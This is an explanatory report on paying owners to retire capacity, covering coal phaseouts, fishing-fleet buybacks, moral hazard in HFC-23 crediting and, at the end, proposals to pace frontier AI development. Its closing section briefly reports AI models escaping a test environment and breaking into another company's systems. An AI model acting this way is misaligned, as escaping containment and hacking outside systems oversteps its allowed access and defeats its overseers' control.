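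LEAG's contract combines the two kinds of payment by including the cost of supporting its workers in the company's compensation. The company receives this money for a defined purpose, but part of a payment described as going to an owner therefore reaches employees. Comparisons of how much different governments pay coal companies should take this into account.

### How other countries paid for coal exits

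The Netherlands gave most coal plant owners a transition period instead of compensation. A 2019 law banned coal in power generation but let the newest plants burn it until the end of 2029. RWE and Uniper had opened large Dutch coal plants only a few years earlier and sued for compensation. In 2022 a court in The Hague rejected their claims, finding that the companies could have foreseen such measures and that the transition period reduced their losses.

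The Dutch approach cost taxpayers far less, but the government could not have known it would win, and the companies also pursued it through investment arbitration. Critics of the German payments told the European Commission that the Netherlands and Britain had shown that cheaper methods were possible. The Commission replied that lignite had not played a comparable role in those countries' electricity supply. Closing a few coastal plants that burn imported coal does not threaten a mining region, so the opposition is smaller.

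Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts*, argue that governments negotiating with single owners tend to overpay because the owners know their own costs better. An auction can reveal those costs, and Germany's was the only coal-closure auction they could study. They conclude that the auction's success depends on whether the plants would have closed anyway, how it interacts with other climate policies, and whether owners gain by waiting. They recommend other approaches, such as help with converting the sites, where a few companies own most of the plants, as with German lignite.

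Nacke, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended to major emitters*, found that more than half of the countries that had pledged to end coal power had policies to compensate those who would lose from it. Countries with more ambitious pledges paid more. Most of the money went to national and regional governments or to companies, and only a small share went directly to workers. This does not prove that compensation led countries to make more ambitious pledges, since rich countries have the money both to compensate and to phase out coal ambitiously.

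The total came to more than $200 billion, about half of it from international schemes. Most of these countries had fairly small coal fleets. Nacke and colleagues estimated that similar payments for China and India would cost about $2.4 trillion if they phased out coal fast enough to limit warming to 2°C, and $3.2 trillion for 1.5°C. Chinese and Indian plants are also much younger than the German units built in the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners have more years of profit to lose.

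## Buying out capacity: fishing fleets

Paying a boat owner to stop fishing differs from paying a power company to close a coal plant, because any other boat may catch the fish left behind, whereas only the company could run the plant. Governments in North America, Europe, Australia and East Asia have bought out boats, licences and nets for decades. When these buyouts disappoint, it is usually because other boats, or more powerful ones, replace those that left.

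### Why fleets outgrow the fish

Fish left in the sea can grow and breed, but a boat owner who leaves them there has no claim on them later. Read and Buck (1997) explain in *Commercial Fishing* that competitors or newcomers would probably catch them, so nobody has much reason to hold back.

Suppose a fishery yields fish worth 2,000 a year and each boat costs 100 a year to run. Ten boats would each earn 200 and make a profit of 100. That profit attracts more boats until there are 20, each earning 100 and making no profit. The extra ten cost 1,000 a year to run and add nothing to the total catch. In practice the result is often worse, because a larger fleet catches fish before they have grown, which reduces the yield.

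A limit on the total catch can protect the fish, but it does not shrink the fleet. Officials close the season once the boats together reach the limit, so each owner tries to catch as much as possible before then. Faster, better-equipped boats catch more in that time, which gives every owner a reason to buy one.

Governments often encouraged fleets to grow. A US law of 1976 aimed to expand the country's fleet and push foreign boats out of waters within 200 miles of the coast. Strabo and colleagues recount that the Pacific coast's fleet of trawlers, boats that drag a net through the water, tripled between 1976 and 1979. The trawlers mainly caught groundfish, species such as sole and rockfish that live near the seabed. By the mid-1980s, landings of some key species had fallen by more than 60 percent, and in 2000 the government declared the fishery a disaster.

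In the example above, buying out ten of the 20 boats would save 1,000 a year. Their owners make no profit, so they would accept little more than what the boats would fetch elsewhere. Few restrictions offer such a large gain for such a small payment. But the ten remaining boats would then make a profit of 100 each, and profits of that size attracted the surplus boats in the first place.

### What a government can buy

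*Buybacks in fisheries*, by Squires, Joseph and Groves, compares programmes that bought boats, licences and gear. A licence alone usually costs less than a boat, and the two together cost most. A government that has already divided the catch into individual shares can also buy those shares.

| Purchase | What the seller can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence only | Fish elsewhere with the boat | The cheapest licences belong to boats that hardly fish |
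| Boat only | Use the licence with another boat, if the rules allow transfers | The new boat may catch more than the old one |
| Boat and licence | Buy another licensed boat | Highest cost |
| Gear, such as a type of net | Fish with other gear | Pressure moves to other species |
| Share of the catch | Keep the boat and catch less | Surplus boats may take years to leave |

Some governments have also paid owners to keep their boats out of a fishery. When Washington State bought salmon licences, it paid more to owners who agreed not to use their boats in the state's commercial salmon fishery for at least ten years, according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*.

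### How a programme runs

Before a government can buy out boats or licences, it needs a register of them that includes each boat's size, engine power and past catches. The European Union began its first two rounds of buyouts without one, and member states measured capacity in different units, so officials struggled to tell how much capacity they had removed.

The boats' revenue is a rough guide to the budget a buyout needs. US officials in New England found that they could buy a boat for about one year's gross revenue, so removing boats that together earn $20 million a year would cost about $20 million. For the Pacific groundfish buyout of 2003, Congress provided $46 million, made up of $10 million in public money and a $36 million loan that the remaining boats would repay.

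The government invited bids on 18 July 2003 and closed the bidding on 29 August. An owner should ask for at least the profit the boat would have earned, plus the cost of scrapping it, minus its scrap value. This is the acceptance price when there is no threat of compulsion, and almost every fishing buyout has been voluntary. One exception was Australia's northern prawn fishery, where owners had to buy 30 percent of their fishing units from other owners or leave. Japan allowed for compulsory sales in a tuna boat buyout but never needed them.

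Officials ranked the Pacific bids by each boat's past revenue per dollar of the bid and accepted 91 of 108 before the money ran out. The boats in the accepted bids made up about a third of the active trawl fleet and had earned 40 percent of the trawlers' revenue in 2002.

The owners who would have to repay the loan then voted on it, knowing how many boats would leave and what share of the past catch those boats had taken. More than 85 percent approved. By 4 December the sold boats had stopped fishing, and their new terms permanently barred them from any commercial fishery.

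Some governments have been less strict about disposal. British Columbia tried to resell the salmon boats it bought to recover some of the cost. Many did not sell quickly, and the government paid to maintain them while they lost value and some sank. The EU let owners send larger boats to fish outside its waters, which may have moved the overfishing elsewhere.

A government can also buy in several rounds. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that repeated rounds are believed to have let British Columbia retire many more large salmon boats between 1998 and 2000, at lower cost, than a single round would have. Officials learn what owners will accept, and owners learn not to make absurd bids. But each purchase makes the remaining licences more valuable, so an owner who waits can ask for more.

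### Who sells first, and what comes back

An owner knows whether the engine needs replacing and whether retirement is near, but the government does not. This affects both the price the government pays and which boats it gets. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* describes several programmes in which the boats sold were older, in poorer repair and worse at catching fish, and many of their owners were close to retirement. The government had paid these owners to leave a little earlier than they would have anyway. Read and Buck likewise found that most buyouts had a fairly small effect on capacity because the oldest and least efficient boats went first.

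As in Germany's coal auctions, the way officials rank bids affects which owners win. If they rank by price per tonne of boat, the least active owners tend to win, because an idle boat is cheap for its size. Ranking by past revenue favours busy boats. New England's buyout also accepted a boat only if groundfish had brought in at least 65 percent of its fishing revenue in three of four earlier years.

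When a government buys out active boats, the idle licences remain. A licence costs little to hold, and many owners keep one in case fishing improves. A successful buyout improves fishing, which gives these owners a reason to start. Sellers can also return to fishing by buying an idle licence for much less than the government paid them.

Buying idle licences as well as active ones may not be enough to reduce capacity. In Australia's South East trawl fishery, owners sold their unused licences and apparently spent the money on the boats they were still using.

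Owners can also make the remaining boats more powerful, which Read and Buck call capital stuffing. In the example of ten boats that each earn 200 and cost 100 to run, one owner might install a bigger engine that costs 40 a year and raises the value of the boat's catch by 60. That owner gains 20 at the others' expense. Once all ten have done the same, each boat again earns 200 but costs 140 to run. The owners have spent two fifths of their profit on engines without increasing the total catch. Owners who expect another buyout have a further reason to invest.

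Limits on boat size help only partly, because owners spend on whatever the rule leaves out. Italy let owners build a new trawler only if they scrapped one at least a fifth larger. The average tonnage of its boats fell, but their engine power, which the rule did not cover, fell less.

### What auditors found in three US fisheries

*Commercial Fisheries* (2000), an audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office, covers buyouts in New England, Washington State and the Bering Sea off Alaska. The buyouts initially removed between 10 and 24 percent of the catch in their fisheries.

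| Programme | Cost ($ million) | Purchase | Share of catch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–1998 | 24.4 | 79 boats with their permits | 19% |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | 90.2 | 9 of 30 factory trawlers | 10% |
| Washington salmon, 1995–1996 | 9.3 | 436 permits | 24% of one fleet's catch |
| Washington salmon, 1998 | 4.7 | 391 permits | 14% of two fleets' combined catch |

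The New England programme bought fewer than 5 percent of the fishery's 1,763 permits and did nothing about idle ones. Soon 62 boats that had not been catching groundfish started to catch them. In 1998 these boats landed 1.5 million pounds, a tenth of what the 79 boats the programme bought out had landed in 1996.

GAO also telephoned the sellers and reached 54 of the 73. Twenty-six of them still fished for groundfish, as owners or as crew. Nine now fished mainly for lobster, which was already overfished in much of the area, and only six had retired. Nine had used the government's money to buy another boat and return to groundfish. Eight of those boats landed 1.5 million pounds in 1998, up from 0.8 million under their previous owners in 1996. Together, the revived boats and the returning sellers had undone about 15 percent of the reduction in catch.

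The buyout looks much less effective when capacity is measured by boat size and engine power, because the 62 revived boats had more than two thirds as much fishing power as the government had bought. They were not using most of it, probably because cod was scarce and the rules limited days at sea, but they could if the stocks recovered. Another 796 permits had annual landings of less than 1,000 pounds or none. The audit compared catches before and after the buyout without a control group, so some of the revived boats might have become active anyway.

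In the Bering Sea, Congress closed the fishery to additional factory trawlers, large ships that catch and process fish on board. The government bought nine of these ships. Eight were scrapped, and the law barred the ninth from US waters. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative and divided the catch, so they no longer raced each other for fish. They then withdrew four more ships without further payment.

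Washington's reductions also held, but this was because the salmon catch fell by 40 percent between 1994 and 1998 and prices weakened, so hardly anyone wanted to return. About 180 permit holders left without taking part in either buyout. Some sellers kept fishing in other states, and many unused permits remained that could be used again if conditions improved.

### A buyout that the remaining fleet repays

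The Pacific groundfish buyout has the best evidence of any programme. The remaining boats repay the buyout loan through a 5 percent fee on their groundfish landings, with smaller amounts from crab and shrimp. In 2011 the government divided the groundfish catch into individual quotas based on each permit's past landings. It gave the remaining permits the shares that would have gone to the departed boats, which were over 40 percent for some valuable species.

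Holland, Steiner and Warlick, in *Can vessel buybacks pay off*, asked whether this inherited quota was worth what it cost. They used the fleet's cost records and the prices owners paid one another for each year's quota. The fleet caught so little of most species that it did not need the inherited quota for them, so the profit estimates covered only the fisheries where it needed that quota.

| Groundfish fleet, yearly average for 2011–2014 | $ million |
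|---|---|
| Profit from inherited quota, before boats' fixed costs | 5.25 |
| Value of inherited quota at market prices | 4.08 |
| Profit from inherited quota, after boats' fixed costs | 2.37 |
| Fees actually paid | 3.31 |
| Level payment that would clear the loan by 2033 | 2.88 |

Whether the buyout paid for itself depends on how much of the boats' fixed costs is charged to the extra fish. It easily did if none is charged, and it fell a little short if a full share is. Holland and colleagues argue for something in between, because catching more fish causes some wear and requires some equipment but seldom another boat. The midpoint is $3.81 million, which covers the level payment. In 2009 and 2010, before the quotas, profit after fixed costs would not have covered it.

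The fleet as a whole probably gained, but some boats paid for gains that went to others. The sellers had caught less than 6 percent of the Pacific whiting, a fish that part of the fleet specialises in, so whiting boats inherited very little quota from them. They still paid $1.86 million a year in fees, for quota that earned them $0.24 million after all costs. The other groundfish boats paid $1.44 million and gained $2.13 million. Newcomers who bought in after the buyout paid the same fee, though they had inherited nothing. The fee was charged to whoever landed the fish, so an owner who sold the year's inherited quota to another boat paid nothing directly. Holland and colleagues suggest charging quota owners instead.

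This method cannot separate the effects of the buyout from those of the quotas. Strabo and colleagues looked only at the years before 2011 and used the fact that sellers were concentrated in certain ports. The departing boats had earned 61 percent of groundfish revenue in Eureka, California, but only 15 percent in San Francisco. If the buyout helped the boats that stayed, those in Eureka should have gained more. The sample was 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish every year from 1994 to 2010.

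Each percentage point of capacity removed from a port raised the revenue of its remaining trawlers by 1.4 percent. For the average reduction of 27.7 percent, this comes to 47 percent more revenue a year. The boats made about as many trips as before but caught more on each. The gains lasted until the quotas began, so capital stuffing had not eliminated them.

After running costs and fees, the 70 boats gained $23.9 million over seven years, or $4.66 for every dollar of fees. That ratio overstates the programme's return, because the boats paid no fees for the first two years and barely reduced the debt in the next five. If the debt is repaid in level payments over 30 years, the ratio is 1.52. It would have been 1.19 if the industry had borrowed the full $46 million. These lower ratios are conservative, because they are based on about half the trawl fleet repaying the whole debt.

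Boats in ports that lost more than 40 percent of their capacity gained about $596,000 each, while those in ports that lost under 10 percent were $10,000 worse off. Trawlers that fished only occasionally and boats that used lines and traps had no detectable gain.

One weakness is that the two groups of ports were already on different trends before 2003, with those that had many sellers doing worse. The estimate is too low if that decline would have continued, and too high if those ports would have recovered anyway. Evidence from crab fishing makes a recovery less likely to explain the gain. The departing boats also held crab permits, which were concentrated in different ports, and crab boats still gained most where the most crab capacity had left.

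### Profits, people and fish

*Having it all* (2017) compares the Pacific programme with buyouts in Australia's South East trawl fishery, British Columbia's salmon fishery and Norway's purse seine fishery, whose boats encircle herring and mackerel with large nets. It draws on earlier studies and interviews with nine experts, so it is better at explaining what happened than at measuring effects.

Profits rose in most of these fisheries, at least for a while. In Australia, the productivity of the remaining boats rose by an average of 39 percent, but the 1998 programme had bought mostly unused capacity, and the government held another buyout in 2005. Norway's purse seine fleet became more profitable only in the mid-1990s, after its programme had ended, and higher fish prices explain much of the improvement. British Columbia met its target of removing 1,400 licences, but profits probably fell,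 because salmon prices and catches did. By then the province was on its fifth buyout. The comparison found no resounding success among the four and attributed this to idle licences and continued investment.

Buyout money seldom reached crew members, who lost their jobs when an owner sold. Italy's first clam buyout was an exception, paying €130,000 for each boat and €6,500 to each crew member who gave up dredging. On the US Pacific coast, Bellingham lost all its groundfish trawlers and Crescent City lost 88 percent, and the shipyards and gear shops that had served them received nothing from the sale. British Columbia offered retraining, but the program was copied from one for factory workers and suited few of the people who needed it.

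The evidence that buyouts rebuild fish stocks is weak. Fewer boats can catch just as many fish, and in the Pacific the average remaining trawler landed more than twice as much groundfish as it would have without the buyout. The limit on the total catch is what protects the fish. A buyout may make a strict limit easier for the industry to accept, because fewer boats have to share the catch. Pacific groundfish recovered, and the fishery earned a sustainability certificate in 2014, but by then it also had individual quotas and years of tighter catch limits. In New England, boats were still catching two of the main cod stocks after the buyout too fast for the stocks to rebuild.

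### What lasting programmes have in common

At a minimum, a buyout requires closing the fishery to new entrants. A ban on new licences is not enough if hundreds of idle ones remain, as happened in New England, because their holders can start using them. Congress avoided this problem in the Bering Sea by limiting the fishery to the ships already working there.

Secure shares of the catch remove the reason for capital stuffing. An owner with a right to 2 percent of the catch cannot get more by buying a faster boat, and saves money by using fewer boats. Before the shares exist, however, owners may fish harder to earn a bigger one. To address this, the Pacific managers announced in 2003 that future shares would depend only on catches up to that year.

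A government might skip the buyout and let owners with quota shares buy each other out. This happened on the Pacific coast after 2011, and the number of active boats outside the whiting fishery fell from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014 without public money. Holland and colleagues reply that the buyout had already brought the first reduction in 2003, and that its loan let small firms share in a consolidation that banks might have financed only for large ones. The buyout may also have made the quotas politically possible, since a smaller, profitable fleet found it easier to agree. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, which relies here on people involved in the fishery, describes a quota system as unimaginable before the buyout, when owners were struggling to pay their mortgages.

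The third common feature is that the owners who remain pay for the buyout. Owners who must repay a loan have reason to reject a purchase that is not worth its price, and the Pacific vote gave them the chance to do so. A compulsory fee also stops each owner from holding back in the hope that others will pay. In Norway, boat owners reportedly planned to finance their own buyout but dropped the plan when the government offered public money.

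In *Vessel buybacks in fisheries*, Graff Zivin and Mullins (2015) model self-financed buyouts and find that a programme's design can greatly change how much capacity leaves. How the cost is divided also matters, because an owner who expects to gain little has good reason to oppose an equal share of a large debt.

Another method needs no loan. If 100 boats fish where 70 would be enough, the government can give each owner seven tenths of a licence and require a whole licence to fish. Owners who want to keep fishing must buy the other three tenths from those who leave. The market sets the price, and every original owner receives something of value.

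It is hard to say how much industry funding by itself contributes to a buyout's success. The buyouts that US fleets wholly or partly financed, in the Pacific and Alaska, were all followed by catch shares, so their success could owe more to the shares than to the source of the money. Groundfish boats on the Pacific coast are still repaying their loan, and officials have lowered the repayment fee in recent years because of financial hardship after the COVID-19 pandemic.

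### Buyouts across borders

A government can close entry to its own waters, but any state may fish on the high seas. Italy paid owners to give up driftnets, long nets that hang in the water, which they used to catch swordfish in the Mediterranean. It offered one allowance for leaving fishing and a smaller one for changing to other gear. According to Squires and colleagues, 129 owners took the first and 634 the second. Other countries' fleets then expanded and caught the swordfish that the Italians had left. This is a clear case of leakage, because competitors received much of the benefit that Italy alone had paid for.

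A buyout of tuna longliners in the Pacific did better because it covered more of the fleet. Longliners trail lines with thousands of hooks and supply tuna for sashimi. Japan set out to remove 130 of them, using government loans that the industry would repay over 20 years, and Taiwan agreed to limit its fleet to 600. The two worked through an industry body, the Organization for the Promotion of Responsible Tuna Fisheries.

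Fleets outside the agreement still grew, especially those with boats under 24 metres. But Japan buys most of the world's sashimi tuna, and a large longliner that could not sell there would struggle to make a profit. The buyers' threat to shut out uncooperative boats gave the programme a means of enforcement that Italy had lacked. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban and an earlier treaty on fur seals worked in a similar way. Nearly all sealskins went to London for processing, so a ban on importing skins from outsiders left those outsiders with almost nowhere to send them.

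Tuna also swim through the waters of coastal states, many of them poor, that have few boats and want more. A freeze on the world's fleet would preserve the advantage of the rich countries that built their fleets first. Squires and colleagues therefore suggest side payments, such as money for technology, or higher contributions from distant fleets when the industry finances a buyout.

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which manages tuna in the eastern Pacific, keeps a closed register of the purse seiners that may fish there, but as a side payment it reserved some extra capacity for coastal states. Anyone else who wants to add a boat must buy one already on the register or retire an equal amount of capacity. A boat keeps its place when it changes flag, so a country can acquire a fleet without increasing the total, although some governments have resisted giving up the capacity when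 a boat leaves their flag. In 2003 the commission also banned trade in tuna caught in breach of its rules, but it set no penalties and did not say how members would enforce the ban against non-member states.

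## How the expectation of payment changes behaviour

A buyout removes existing boats, but owners who expect one may buy boats because of it. This is moral hazard. Coase noticed the same problem with a rancher, who might enlarge the herd in order to be paid to shrink it.

The expectation of compensation can lead owners to start activities that the government then pays them to stop. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and would earn 90 before the government closes it. Without compensation, the owner would lose 10 and so would not build it. If the owner expects to receive 20 on closure, building it yields a gain of 10. The 20 is a transfer from taxpayers to the owner, so the country still loses 10, plus any harm the plant does while it runs.

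The prospect of payment can also keep an old plant open. An owner who loses 5 a year would normally close the plant at once, but will keep it open for two more years to receive a payment of 20.

### The case against full compensation, and the replies

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) studied this problem for land that a government may take for public use. *Takings and Givings* (Shapiro, 2012) retells the argument with an example. A landowner can borrow at 8 percent to put up a building that earns 9 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the government will take the site for a road. The building therefore earns 7.2 percent on average, less than the loan costs, so it is not worth putting up. An owner who expects no compensation will leave the site empty, but one who expects full compensation will build, because the return is 9 percent either way.

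The expectation of payment distorts an owner's decision to build when the payment grows with the investment. A fixed sum that the owner would receive with or without the building does not affect the decision.

Blume and colleagues found that paying nothing is efficient when the government's choice of site does not depend on how owners use their land. When it does, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient, because an owner can invest to influence the choice. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found instead that investment is efficient under any compensation rule if the landowners themselves authorise how much land the government acquires. That condition might describe a small town voting on a road, but it fits an industry paid from other people's taxes much less well.

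Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the case against compensation to legal change in general. A company that builds a factory takes the risk that demand will fall, and nobody compensates it if that happens. Kaplow saw the risk of a new law as much the same. Companies that bear this risk have a reason to consider whether the state is likely to restrict what they do, and they can insure themselves or spread their investments. Adler points out in *Legal Transitions* that the argument applies where the new law is desirable.

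Kaplow also rejected the claim that owners deserve payment because they relied on the old law, reasoning that everyone knows legislatures change laws. Germany's Constitutional Court took a different view of the nuclear allowances, but those owners had given something up in return for a specific promise. In *Transition Policy* (2003), Kaplow wrote that readers had sometimes taken the 1986 article too far, and he partly blamed its "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

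One reply is that having to pay makes governments more careful. Blume and colleagues allowed an exception for "fiscal illusion", where officials count only the costs that appear in their budget. To such officials, a restriction that costs owners 100 looks free if the owners are not compensated. Shapiro adds that compensation makes it expensive for a majority to enrich itself at a minority's expense, but that a government short of money may drop policies that would benefit the public if it has to compensate. According to Doran, the legal scholar Kyle Logue argued that a firm promise of full relief would limit opportunistic changes to tax law.

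The other, political reply is that Kaplow's argument is of little help to a government that needs the losers' votes to pass the law. An extract from Michael Trebilcock's book *Dealing with Losers*, published by Policy Options (2014), treats easing the losers' costs as central to getting reforms adopted at all.

Considering when an investment was made resolves much of the disagreement about compensation. If a plant was built before anyone imagined a restriction, paying the owner cannot change the decision to build it and may win the owner's consent. Paying for a plant built last year, when a ban was already under discussion, rewards a bad investment decision. But owners judge how governments will treat the second kind of investment by how they treat the first.

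### Factories that earned more from waste than from their product

The best-documented case concerns HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their targets by buying credits for emission cuts in developing countries. Each credit stood for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Factories that burned their HFC-23 could sell these credits.

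Wara calculated in *The CDM* (2008) that making each kilogram of refrigerant also produced about 0.03 kg of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kg of carbon dioxide.

| Per kilogram of refrigerant | € |
|---|---|
| Credits, at €10 each | 3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the waste gas | 0.09 |
| Gain from destroying it | 3.42 |
| Wholesale price of the refrigerant | 1.60 |

The credits were worth 39 times the cost of destroying the HFC-23 and more than twice the price of the refrigerant, HCFC-22. Nineteen plants, which made nearly all the HCFC-22 in the developing world, joined the scheme. Wara estimated that paying directly to destroy all of the developing world's HFC-23 would have cost about $31 million a year. Buyers of credits were likely to spend at least €250 million.

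The scheme's board recognised that factories might make refrigerant just to earn credit for burning the waste. It therefore admitted only plants that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and gave no credit for waste above 3 percent of output. The American company DuPont had cut its own rate to 1.3 percent and wanted that to be the limit. Producers in developing countries replied that their plants could not match it.

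The participating plants reported an average waste rate of 2.99 percent, almost exactly the limit. Their output had also grown by 50 percent in the years that set their baselines, compared with the 33 percent analysts had predicted. Wara called this evidence circumstantial, because demand for refrigerant was rising quickly and public data could not show why a plant had expanded.

Later evidence was stronger. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) reported that several plants had made less refrigerant, or more variable amounts, before the credits began, and then made exactly as much each year as was eligible for credits. Lambert Schneider then analysed the plants' monitoring data. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, quotes Schneider's conclusion that the scheme's rules, not market demand, determined output in these cases. According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a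 UN panel confirmed major loopholes in the crediting method, and the board suspended the method in 2010.

The net effect on emissions is harder to establish. Because of the limits, some plants also destroyed gas they earned nothing for, which offsets at least part of the excess credits.

The credits also gave governments a reason not to regulate. If China had required its factories to destroy the gas, they would have lost their eligibility, because the scheme paid only for cuts that would not have happened anyway. China instead taxed the credit revenue at 65 percent and put the money into a fund for sustainable development.

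In 2011 the EU, the largest buyer of HFC-23 credits, decided to stop accepting them in its carbon market, and the ban took effect in 2013. Factories then had little financial reason to keep burning the gas. China later subsidised its destruction, and in 2016 India ordered producers to destroy it at their own expense. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues reported from air measurements that global emissions had reached about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year, although these measures should have cut them steeply. Some of this probably came from newer plants that had never qualified for credits, so the end of payment cannot explain all of it. Still, years of very generous payments had not lastingly changed how the industry handled its waste.

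### Boats bought in order to be bought out

The evidence from fishing is mostly theoretical, but the possible damage is large. In *Fishing Capacity and Resource Management Objectives*, Munro and Clark give an example in which 50 boats are enough to take the permitted catch. A boat costs $500,000 and has no resale value, the fleet earns $5 million a year after running costs, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Anyone may enter the fishery until its tenth year, when the government closes entry and buys out all but 50 boats at $1.1 million each.

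| | Owners do not expect the buyout | Owners expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Boats bought at the start | 110 | 476 |
| Surplus boats | 60 | 426 |
| Money wasted on building surplus boats | $30 million | $213 million |
| Cost of buying them out | $66 million | $469 million |

A payment of $1.1 million in ten years is worth about $424,000 today, so an owner who expects it is in effect paying $76,000 for a $500,000 boat. If the government had done nothing, the waste would have been $30 million. Even a buyout that works perfectly in year ten leaves the country much worse off than that.

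The model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that owners know the date and price of the buyout in advance. Munro and Clark acknowledge that real owners face uncertainty, but think it foolish to assume that they learn nothing from past schemes. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, conclude that buyouts generally harm both the fishery's economic performance and conservation once owners anticipate them. This can happen even if owners do not expect a particular programme. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* notes that buyouts can signal that losses in the industry will always be limited, which attracts cautious investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

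In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark and colleagues found that combining a buyout with individual catch quotas does not reliably solve the problem, and suggested that managers may also need taxes.

### Why "never again" is hard to believe

A government could announce that this buyout is the last, but its interests change once people have invested. Suppose it has promised never to pay, and an owner builds a plant anyway. The plant will do another 50 in harm, and the owner would close it for 20. If the government has no other way to stop the harm, keeping its promise leaves the public 30 worse off than paying. The owner can work this out before building. Economists call this a time consistency problem, because the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

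In Calel's account of HFC-23, the board would have preferred that nobody build a plant to earn credits, and it could threaten to withhold them. But once a plant was running, the board could get the gas destroyed only by granting credits, so developers had no reason to believe the threat. Calel argues that repeating the threat to one developer after another would not make it credible, because developers do best by always building and each refusal leaves the gas undestroyed. That seems too pessimistic, since a developer who is refused credits loses money, and that may discourage the next one from building.

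The argument is also weaker for a government than for a board that can only grant or refuse credits. A government that can ban an activity without paying doesn't need to give in to demands for payment. Under the Dutch coal law, a refusal to pay was believable because the state could enforce the ban and then won in court. A promise never to pay again is much less believable where courts would award full compensation, or where the payer is a group of foreign states with no power over the plant.

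### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is a cut-off date, after which new capacity does not qualify for payment. In 1995, the Multilateral Fund stopped paying to convert equipment installed after July of that year. For HFCs, UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives cut-off dates of 1 January 2020 for most developing countries and 1 January 2024 for those with later baselines.

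A cut-off date works best if it has already passed when owners learn of it. The parties agreed to cut HFCs in October 2016, so companies in the first group had more than three years to install equipment that would still qualify, and those in the second had more than seven. The harm was probably limited, because the Fund pays a factory only for the extra cost of switching, so there is little profit in installing equipment just to have it replaced. Cut-offs also leave newer capacity untreated. The HFC-23 scheme excluded new plants, which limited the number of dubious credits, but Wara pointed out that those plants would keep releasing their gas.

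Historical baselines raise a similar problem. If a government will hand out pollution or fishing rights in proportion to past use, each firm gains by polluting or fishing more beforehand. Costello and Grainger (2022) show in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that this can leave the environment worse off than if nobody had expected regulation. The EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and based allowances on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have encouraged companies to emit more in those years.

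Governments can choose a baseline period from before the announcement, as managers of the Pacific groundfish fishery did. Costello and Grainger doubt that this will keep working, because firms now expect such markets and many places have no reliable early records. They propose "reverse grandfathering", which gives more free rights to firms that used less beforehand. This reverses the incentive to use more beforehand, but some firms would still prefer the traditional rule, and the government often needs the consent of heavy users.

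Partial payment reduces the temptation but does not always remove it. In the opening example, any payment below 10 leaves the plant unprofitable, so halving the 20 removes the reason to build. The same cut would have done little about HFC-23, because even after China's 65 percent tax, a factory kept about €1.14 per kilogram of refrigerant from the credits. Schneider proposed giving credits for only part of the gas destroyed, but Calel doubted that the board could commit to this. Low payments also fail to win over owners who invested long ago in good faith and have much more to lose.

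Payments that fall over time, like the ceilings in Germany's hard-coal auctions, discourage owners from holding out if the fall exceeds what an owner earns by waiting. If a plant makes 15 a year and the offer drops from 100 to 90, the owner gains 5 by staying open another year. If it drops to 80, the owner loses 5. A falling schedule does not stop owners from building plants before it starts, and it fails if they expect the government to raise the offer when too few of them accept.

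Paying only the cost of abatement removes most of the profit from creating a problem to solve it. At €0.09 per kilogram, no factory would have made extra refrigerant just to be paid for destroying the waste. Schneider suggested paying for HFC-23 destruction directly through a multilateral fund, and Calel thought this might be better if the board could not make its threats credible. The Multilateral Fund now covers the cost of reducing HFC-23 emissions where countries need to do so to comply with the Kigali Amendment.

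This method gives the owner no reason to volunteer, so it requires a legal obligation, and the payer still has to check the bills. It also does not work for plant closures. The Fund can pay HFC producers for lost profit when they shut a plant, much as it did with CFC producers, and this again gives producers who expect the payment a reason to build plants.

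## What paying frontier AI developers could look like

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026 the leading developers, their staff and members of the US Congress began to discuss "pacing", which means limiting how fast those models improve. Hardly any of this discussion is about paying the companies. By December 2026 it was difficult to find anyone who had publicly offered a developer money to pause training, retire its chips or sell itself and close. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) had already considered rewarding developers as well as penalising them. The nearest thing to payment in current proposals is permission to keep earning money from existing models while training slows.

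### Restraint without payment

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for money. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies wanted one set of rules for everyone.

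Some developers slowed down anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, to pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment, and that it kept selling its current models.

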